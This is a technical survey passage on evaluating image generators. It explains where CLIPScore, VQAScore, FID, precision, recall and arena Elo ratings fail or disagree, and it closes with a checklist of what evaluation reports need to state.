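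Much of a typical score is a baseline that almost any image would get. A blank canvas has an average cosine similarity of 0.176 with ImageNet class names, compared with 0.267 for real photographs. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) found in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* that nearly blank images optimised for CLIPScore can score higher than real photographs.

*Exposing Blindspots* shows the same insensitivity to a generator's own mistakes. Over five rounds of editing, people's ratings of image quality fell by 44%, but the average CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2. In *4-Doodle* (2025), a paper on generating animated sketches, a drawing of half a fish scored 0.300, higher than a refined drawing, which scored 0.285. This is a single example, but such mistakes are to be expected because the score responds more to whether a fish is present than to whether it is complete.

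CLIPScore can also move when nothing visible has changed. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, made an invisible change to images from Stable Diffusion 3 by adding 1 to every pixel value below 255. On a scale of 100, CLIPScore moved by 0.74 on average and by 7.30 in the worst case. When they scored four generators on 1,000 COCO prompts, the best, Stable Diffusion 3 (26.39), was 0.63 above the worst, the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (25.76). If the shifts in single images go both ways, they partly cancel in an average over 1,000, so this is a bigger problem when CLIPScore is used to choose between individual images.

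### Counting, position, attributes and word order

CLIPScore is also an unreliable measure of how well an image matches its prompt when the prompt does more than name objects. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, blame CLIP's text encoder, which earlier researchers had found to act like a "bag of words", so that it can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

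Gomes and colleagues' 2026 tests show where CLIPScore begins to have trouble. Each test pairs an image with a correct caption and a slightly altered one, and measures how often a score rates the correct caption higher. Guessing gives 50%. The last column is for VQAScore, a newer score from Lin and colleagues computed with a model that answers questions about images.

| What is wrong with the altered caption | CLIPScore, ViT-B/32 | CLIPScore, ViT-L/14 | VQAScore |
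|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 93.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| One attribute replaced | 82.6% | 84.9% | 94.5% |
| One relation replaced | 69.1% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Two attributes swapped | 68.0% | 70.0% | 93.5% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.2% | 61.6% | 82.9% |
| Wrong spatial relation | 60.6% | 63.4% | 82.2% |
| Wrong number, in the hardest of three counting tests | 56.4% | 58.2% | 80.0% |
| Error after the 77th token | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.1% |

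CLIPScore is nearly perfect at detecting an altered caption that names an object missing from the picture, but close to chance when the caption attaches the right words to the wrong things. The larger network adds less than three points in each of the hard cases. *WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, reports the same kind of failure in generated images, where CLIPScore stayed high after a generator swapped the colours of two subjects.

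The zeros in the last row occur because CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), around 50 or 60 English words, and the software drops the rest. This leaves the two captions identical, so they get the same score and neither can win. Some of the 200 detailed prompts in *JoLT* exceed this limit. The image loses detail too, since shrinking a 1,024-pixel square to 224 pixels per side discards about 95% of its pixels.

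Text inside an image can also raise its score. *DiagramEval* (2025), a paper on diagrams generated by language models, shows a badly connected diagram that received a high CLIPScore because it contained all the text in its caption.

### Flipped photographs and loaded adjectives

The previous tests changed the meaning of a caption and checked whether the score fell. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead took photographs with one main object and plain captions such as "There is a dog.", and made changes that should not affect how well the two match.

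| Change | Typical effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Flip the photograph top to bottom | 6% to 8% higher |
| Move the object from top left to bottom right | 7% to 9% higher |
| Rotate the photograph by 10 degrees | Shift of 4% to 6% |
| Add "African" before the object | About 7% lower |
| Add "American" or "European" | About 1% higher |
| Add "cheap" | About 2% higher |
| Add "expensive" | About 6% lower |

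The first three rows cover all five scores the researchers tested, and the others cover only CLIPScore. For 97.3% of 480 pairs checked, a majority of annotators found both versions acceptable. A score might reasonably drop when a caption adds a detail that the picture can't confirm, but the drop should be the same for "American bed" and "African bed" with the same photograph. The researchers trace part of the difference to CLIP's text vectors, in which some adjectives lie closer to words with negative meanings.

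They then found that, for pairs of captioning systems whose scores differed by 0.7%, moving the object reversed the CLIPScore ranking in about 36% of cases, and flipping the photograph reversed it in 28%. These rates overstate the danger to a leaderboard, because by their formula each case is a single image, while a leaderboard averages over thousands. The shifts are still large compared with the differences that papers report. In Zhang and Wan's comparison, Stable Diffusion 3 led Stable Diffusion 1.5 by only 2.4%. Scores also peaked when the main object was fairly large, so a generator that frames its subjects that way could gain several percent without following its prompts any better.

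Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much each image-text pair's score moves under such changes and subtracting a share of that movement from the score. This roughly halved the shifts in score and kept nearly the same agreement with other caption scores.

### Asking a model whether the image shows the prompt

Most successors to CLIPScore use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and produces an answer. One group of methods breaks the prompt into parts. TIFA turns "parent pointing at child" into questions such as "who is pointing at the child?" and reports the share that the model answers correctly. A language model writes the questions, and Lin and colleagues show that they can be flawed. For a prompt in which one person talks happily on the phone while another sits angrily, a method called Davidsonian generated "is the someone happy?", which doesn't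 specify which person.

VQAScore asks one question about the whole prompt, such as "Does this figure show 'the moon is over the cow'?", and requests a yes or a no. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(i, t) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid i,\ \text{question}(t))$$

CLIP compresses the image and the text into separate vectors before comparing them. A vision-language model processes the image and the question together, so what it extracts from the image can depend on the question. CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained for this purpose, keeps CLIP's image network but replaces its text network with a language model that can use word order.

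In Gomes and colleagues' 2026 comparison, VQAScore passed both tests on 44.8% of the Winoground puzzles. CLIPScore with ViT-L/14 passed both on 9.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. VQAScore also scored higher than CLIPScore in every row of the table of altered captions, by at least 17 points in the rows about relations, swaps, position and number.

VQAScore also separates generators more clearly. Zhang and Wan's four generators all scored between 25.6 and 26.4 on CLIPScore, but on VQAScore, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 91 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 76. Zhang and Wan generated all the images three times with different random seeds. The VQAScore ranking of the four models was the same each time, while the order of the bottom two changed under CLIPScore.

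VQAScore also has weaknesses. The invisible change to the pixels moved it by only 0.44 on average, but the score of one image, for the prompt "a sculpture of a green hot rod on a city sidewalk", dropped from 43.85 to 33.49. A clear lead in the average can also overstate how consistently one model beats another. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged about 4.5 points higher than its predecessor, Stable Diffusion XL, but scored higher on only 60% of the prompts.

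VQAScore does worse than CLIPScore on ordinary captions. Its τ with the Flickr8K-Expert ratings was 41.0, compared with 52.3 for CLIPScore with ViT-B/32, and it needs about 500 times as much computation for each pair. Gomes and colleagues built their own score, BEiTScore, from a smaller question-answering model, which they trained first on deliberately wrong captions and then on human ratings. The larger of its two versions reached 60.2 on Flickr8K-Expert with less than a tenth of VQAScore's computation, but passed only 34.5% of the Winoground puzzles.

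VQAScore is a better choice than CLIPScore for text-to-image work, where prompts often specify colours, counts and positions. A high VQAScore isn't evidence of good image quality, because the score only measures whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

### Generators optimised to raise CLIPScore

Optimising an image for CLIPScore shows what the score leaves out. Ganz and Elad did this without a separate generator, starting from random pixels and adjusting them for 50 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. They used versions of CLIP that they had retrained to make the results look more natural. They generated 30,000 images from COCO captions and scored them with FID and with the cosine from the ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP, multiplied by 100.

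| Method | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels optimised with a retrained ViT-B/32 | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Pixels optimised with a much larger retrained network | 23.4 | 33.5 |
| NÜWA, a text-to-image model | 12.9 | 34.3 |
| CogView, a text-to-image model | 27.1 | 33.2 |

The method with the highest CLIP similarity in their comparison had one of the worst FIDs. They also added a step to CLIPAG, an earlier method of theirs, to score many altered copies of the picture at once. CLIP similarity rose from 30.3 to 33.4 and FID improved from 82.0 to 47.6, but the images were still unrealistic, which they blame on the same step.

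Drawing programs that optimise for CLIP can also produce images that score well but look little like the text. CLIPDraw adjusts the curves of a drawing until CLIP matches it to a text, scoring many altered copies of the drawing as it does so. When Ganz and Elad removed the altered copies, CLIP still gave some drawings a high probability for the right text, although they looked little like what it described.

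Few developers optimise pixels directly, but many use scores of this kind to select images or to reward a model in training. Hessel and colleagues suggested CLIPScore as a reward for captioning models. Selection can improve results if the score is good enough. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that generating nine images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest VQAScore raised human ratings of prompt alignment more than selecting with any other score it tried. After this selection, the VQAScore of the chosen images no longer shows how well the generator follows prompts, because each value is the best of nine. A fair comparison would use human ratings or a score that played no part in the selection.

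## Comparing models when the scores disagree

When two models' scores come from different papers, they usually also reflect differences in the teams' software and settings. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels by computing every score with one pipeline. They generated 50,000 images with each model's official code, 50 per class, and used the full training set as the FID reference dataset. They also scored ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

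VAR-d30 and RAE-XL illustrate the disagreement well. VAR-d30 builds an image from discrete codes at ten successively finer scales. RAE-XL is a diffusion model that takes 50 steps and has fewer than half as many weights as VAR-d30.

| Images | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 1.68 | 232.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 304.6 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
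| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 261.0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

RAE-XL's FID is better than VAR-d30's, and even better than the photographs'. VAR-d30 has a better Inception Score and higher precision. RAE-XL's recall is level with that of the photographs, while VAR-d30's is well below it.

These results are compatible. VAR-d30's images are easy to classify and close to real ones, but they cover less of the variety of real images. The Inception Score doesn't reflect that loss, because both models receive every class label equally often, but the loss does raise VAR-d30's FID.

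Lee and Pak measured how well precision alone and recall alone explained the variation in Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID on each of six reference datasets. With ImageNet as the reference, recall accounted for 95% of the variation and precision for 69%. With CelebA-HQ faces, precision accounted for 95% and recall for almost none. Each figure comes from only eight settings of one model, but Yang and colleagues' ImageNet table has a similar pattern for recall. Its generators with an FID below 1.3 all have a recall of at least 0.66, and those with an FID of 1.97 or more all have a recall of at most 0.63.

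### What beating real photographs means

An FID below 1.68 means that a generator's Inception features have a mean and covariance closer to the training set's than the validation images' features do. The generator has an advantage over the validation images because it learned from the training images and its developers often choose the sampling settings that give the lowest FID.

The result also depends on which real photographs serve as the baseline. In a test by Vashist and colleagues, 50,000 random training photographs had an FID of 0.85 and an Inception Score of 331.7, which is about 100 points higher than the validation photographs' Inception Score. Neither VAR-d30 nor RAE-XL matches the training photographs on either metric.

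A generator can get a better FID than the validation images without producing images that are more realistic than photographs. Of the six networks in FDr⁶, only Inception-v3 places RAE-XL's images closer to the training set than the validation images are. People also preferred photographs to every generator's images in Yang and colleagues' study. However, the study sampled each generator at the settings that gave its best FID, and some might have done better with settings chosen for appearance.

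### One model with two FIDs

Vashist and colleagues also scored VAR-d30 and got an FID of 1.63, a precision of 0.26, and a recall of 0.38. Yang and colleagues got an FID of 1.97, a precision of 0.82, and a recall of 0.59.

The precision and recall differ because Vashist and colleagues used DINOv2 features and *k* = 1. Most of the FID gap probably comes from sample size, since they generated 100,000 images per model. Sample size adds about 0.85 to the FID of 50,000 real photographs, so doubling the set should lower the FID by about 0.4. Vashist and colleagues' FIDs are 0.28 to 0.39 lower for the nine original generators that both teams scored.

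Both teams ranked those nine generators in the same order, apart from one tie, but mixing scores from the two tables can reverse the order. In each table, the one-step generator iMF-XL has a better FID than VAR-d30 (1.82 against 1.97, and 1.48 against 1.63). Someone who took iMF-XL's 1.82 from one paper and VAR-d30's 1.63 from the other would wrongly conclude that VAR-d30 has the better FID.

### When FID disagrees with most other scores

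Drifting-L, another one-step generator, has a better FID than iMF-XL in both tables but does worse on most other measures. Vashist and colleagues found a Fréchet distance of 213 for Drifting-L and 139 for iMF-XL with DINOv2 features, and iMF-XL also did better on both Chamfer scores. In Yang and colleagues' table, Drifting-L has the worse FDr⁶ and the lower Inception Score.

The choice of feature network explains much of this disagreement. With Inception features, the two generators have nearly the same precision (0.79 and 0.78) and identical recall (0.63). With DINOv2 features, iMF-XL scores higher on both. The evidence for iMF-XL comes from several networks and two teams, so it outweighs the other generator's FID lead of under 0.3.

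FID and recall rank BigGAN and single-step IMM, a newer generator, in opposite orders. BigGAN has the better FID, 6.67 against 8.11, but its recall is only 0.06 against 0.38, and its output looks less varied in Vashist and colleagues' sample images. On ImageNet, models with better FID usually have better recall too, but this pair is an exception, so a paper that claims better variety needs to report recall or coverage as well as FID.

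### How the guidance scale moves the scores apart

A single model can produce the same kind of disagreement when its developers change one setting. In classifier-free guidance, a diffusion model makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without it, and moves further in the direction that separates them:

$$\hat v = v_{\varnothing} + \omega\,(v_c - v_{\varnothing})$$

Here *v*꜀ is the prediction with the prompt, *v*∅ is the prediction without it, and ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the result is *v*꜀. Larger values increase the difference the prompt makes.

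*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at seven guidance scales, using 30,000 COCO captions and 50 steps. CLIPScore is on a scale of 100.

| Guidance scale | FID | CMMD | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | 25.15 | −0.29 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | 25.69 | −0.09 |
| 4.5 | 10.64 | 0.548 | 25.94 | 0.01 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 26.11 | 0.07 |
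| 6.5 | 13.22 | 0.577 | 26.23 | 0.12 |
| 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 26.30 | 0.15 |
| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 26.37 | 0.17 |

A developer choosing by FID would pick a scale of 2.5, the lowest tested. One choosing by CMMD would pick 3.5, and one choosing by CLIPScore or ImageReward would pick 8.5.

FID worsens because stronger guidance moves every image towards what the model associates most strongly with its prompt. Pictures of zebras then look more alike, while COCO's photographs of zebras vary in distance, light and background. Changing the amount of truncation in a GAN has a similar effect. Extra sampling steps also raised ImageReward while worsening FID on COCO.

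The settings with the lowest FID don't produce the best images. At a guidance scale of 2.5, the sample images have degraded details or miss parts of their prompts. ImageReward scores support that judgement, but they are a model's estimate of human preference and partly reward prompt alignment, so they would be expected to rise with guidance. The table also gives no reason to keep raising the scale, since the last increase, from 7.5 to 8.5, adds only 0.07 to CLIPScore and worsens FID by 0.8.

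The guidance scale can also make a shortcut look like an improvement. Selective Guidance saves computation by leaving out the second prediction in some of the steps. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the usual scale of 7.5, it cuts the number of network runs from 100 to 70 and improves FID from 14.13 to 12.90. But ImageReward falls from 0.15 to −0.07 and CLIPScore from 26.30 to 25.60, much as they would if the guidance scale were lowered. Ordinary guidance at 4.5 still needs the full 100 runs but beats Selective Guidance on all four scores, which a comparison at a single guidance scale would have missed.

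### Plots of FID against CLIPScore

Early text-to-image papers dealt with the problem by plotting a curve for each model. They generated images at many guidance scales, computed FID and CLIPScore at each scale, and plotted each pair of scores as a point. One model is clearly better than another if it has a lower FID at every level of CLIPScore. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much prompt alignment the user needs.

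*GLIDE* (2021) used three such plots to compare two ways of steering a diffusion model on COCO captions, classifier-free guidance and CLIP guidance, which uses a CLIP network to steer the image towards the text. Classifier-free guidance was best or nearly best on two of the plots. On the third, which plotted CLIP score against FID, CLIP guidance was far ahead. But people who compared the images preferred classifier-free guidance for both quality and agreement with the prompt. CLIP guidance probably did so well on the third plot because steering with one CLIP network raises the score from another without improving the picture as much.

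*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (April 2022), the paper on OpenAI's unCLIP, described measuring FID on COCO's validation set as standard practice. It reported an FID of 10.39 for unCLIP and also plotted a learned aesthetic score against recall. Guidance raised the aesthetic scores of both unCLIP and GLIDE, but unCLIP didn't lose recall.

A month later, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced Google's Imagen and reported most of its design experiments as curves of CLIP score against FID. It computed FID on images generated from 30,000 random COCO captions, with the full validation set as the reference. The paper acknowledged that FID doesn't fully match perceived quality and that CLIP can't count objects, so it also had human raters compare 200 generated images with the real photographs for the same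 captions.

*Muse* (2023) shows why the whole curve of FID against CLIP score matters. Its 3-billion-parameter model had an FID of 7.88 and a CLIP score of 0.32 (an unscaled cosine similarity). Imagen had a slightly better FID of 7.27 at a CLIP score of about 0.27, and reached 0.29 only when its FID was around 20. Although Imagen had the better best FID, Muse is the better choice on the two scores together for anyone who cares how closely images match the prompt.

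These plots showed the trade-off but couldn't correct the faults of the two scores, and confidence in COCO FID was already weakening. *Paragraph-to-Image Generation with Information-Enriched Diffusion Model* (2023) reported an FID of 9.64, worse than two larger models, and argued that human evaluation is more authoritative. That argument is convenient for a model that trails on FID, but the later human studies mostly support it.

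### What reports on recent models publish

*i1* (2026) lists five benchmarks that recent image model reports commonly use, and neither FID nor CLIPScore is among them. GenEval tests a fixed set of object attributes and relationships. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench test how well a model follows detailed prompts, and PRISM-Bench also rates aesthetics. CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench check whether the text inside an image matches the prompt. *i1* cites earlier work that found GenEval scores don't align with human judgement, and it reports them only for completeness. GenEval is also the only one of the five on which the i1 model doesn't lead the other fully open models, but the doubts about GenEval came from other researchers.

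Many of these benchmarks use another model as the judge. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) uses one trained on more than 130,000 image-prompt pairs that 80 professional artists labelled. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) uses TIFA, with GPT-4o writing the questions and two smaller models answering them. These scores depend on the judge much as FID depends on Inception-v3, so scores from papers that use different judges aren't comparable.

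The other common result is a rating from a human preference arena. A visitor sees two images for the same prompt without knowing which models made them and votes for one. Software converts the votes into Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that further training raised the LMArena score of the open model FLUX.2-dev from 1132.8 to 1202.1. By the formula, the improved model should win about 60% of votes against the original. The paper's best model, built on Ideogram-4, leads the next open model by 19.5 points, or about 53% of votes. A lead of that size determines which model ranks higher, but most users wouldn't notice it from a few images.

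Teams without access to a public arena can run their own blind votes. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes one comparing nine models, with one image per prompt from a random seed so that nobody could pick the best of several. The ratings matched LMArena's order exactly, with a correlation of 0.986, though the comparison covers at most nine models. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for the leading image models, also checks its automatic scores against arena ratings.

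Arena votes compare single images, so a model's rating doesn't drop if it returns nearly the same picture every time someone repeats a prompt. Recall and coverage remain useful because the newer methods rarely measure variety. Arena ratings are also meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

### Choosing scores by the question

*EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024) is a library of evaluation code designed for this problem, which pairs each question with a fixed set of datasets and scores. To study the trade-off between quality, diversity and prompt alignment, for example, the library computes precision, coverage and VQAScore on COCO and plots them against each other. In the paper's tests, FID did not show whether a model's strength was quality or diversity, and the ranking of models for prompt alignment could change with the score or the dataset.

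The table extends the same idea to the scores covered so far.

| Question | Scores | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Do single images look real? | Precision or density, then blind human judgement | Validation images |
| Does the set have the variety of real images? | Recall and coverage | The same number of validation images |
| Does each image show its prompt? | VQAScore, or CLIPScore if prompts only name objects | Other models on the same prompts |
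| How close is the set to one dataset? | FID and a Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | Validation images |
| Which images do people prefer? | Blind pairwise votes | Other models in the same vote |

A comparison can then follow five steps:

1. Pick the question, and the score that answers it, before computing anything.
2. Score every model with one pipeline, and score real validation images too if the score uses a reference dataset.
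3. Run each model at several guidance scales and compare the curves, or compare the models at equal CLIPScore or equal recall.
4. Repeat with new random seeds, and ignore any gap that is no larger than the spread.
5. If two scores still disagree, find out whether they measure different things or use different networks. In the first case, return to the question. In the second, ask people to compare the images without knowing which model made them.

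The choice between VAR-d30 and RAE-XL depends on the use. RAE-XL is the better choice for building a synthetic training set, which needs variety. VAR-d30 has higher precision, so it is worth trying for someone who wants one clear picture per class, though they should look at the images first. RAE-XL is closer to ImageNet overall when measured with wider networks.

*Seeing Through Preferences* trains with ImageReward and one version of an aesthetic score, so it also reports three scores that were not used in training.

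### What a report must state

A table of FID scores can mislead if it leaves out the number of images used. The main results in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* list an FID of 14.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68.2 for the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The paper states that it used 30,000 images for the first and 1,000 for the second, so readers can tell that the two scores aren't comparable. ImageReward, which doesn't depend on the number of images in the same way, is 0.15 for the old model and 1.04 for the new one.

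To let someone else reproduce its numbers, a report needs to state:

- the model version, the rule for choosing the snapshot, and the image resolution
- the guidance scale, sampler, number of steps and any truncation
- the prompts or class labels, and any automatic rewriting of the prompts
- the reference dataset, its split and the number of reference images
- the number of generated images
- the feature network and its weights file
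- the software package, resizing filter and file format
- *k* for precision and recall, and the number of splits for the Inception Score
- the CLIP version, multiplier and prefix for CLIPScore
- the judge model for any question-based score
- the number of runs and the spread between them
- the scores of real validation images under the same settings
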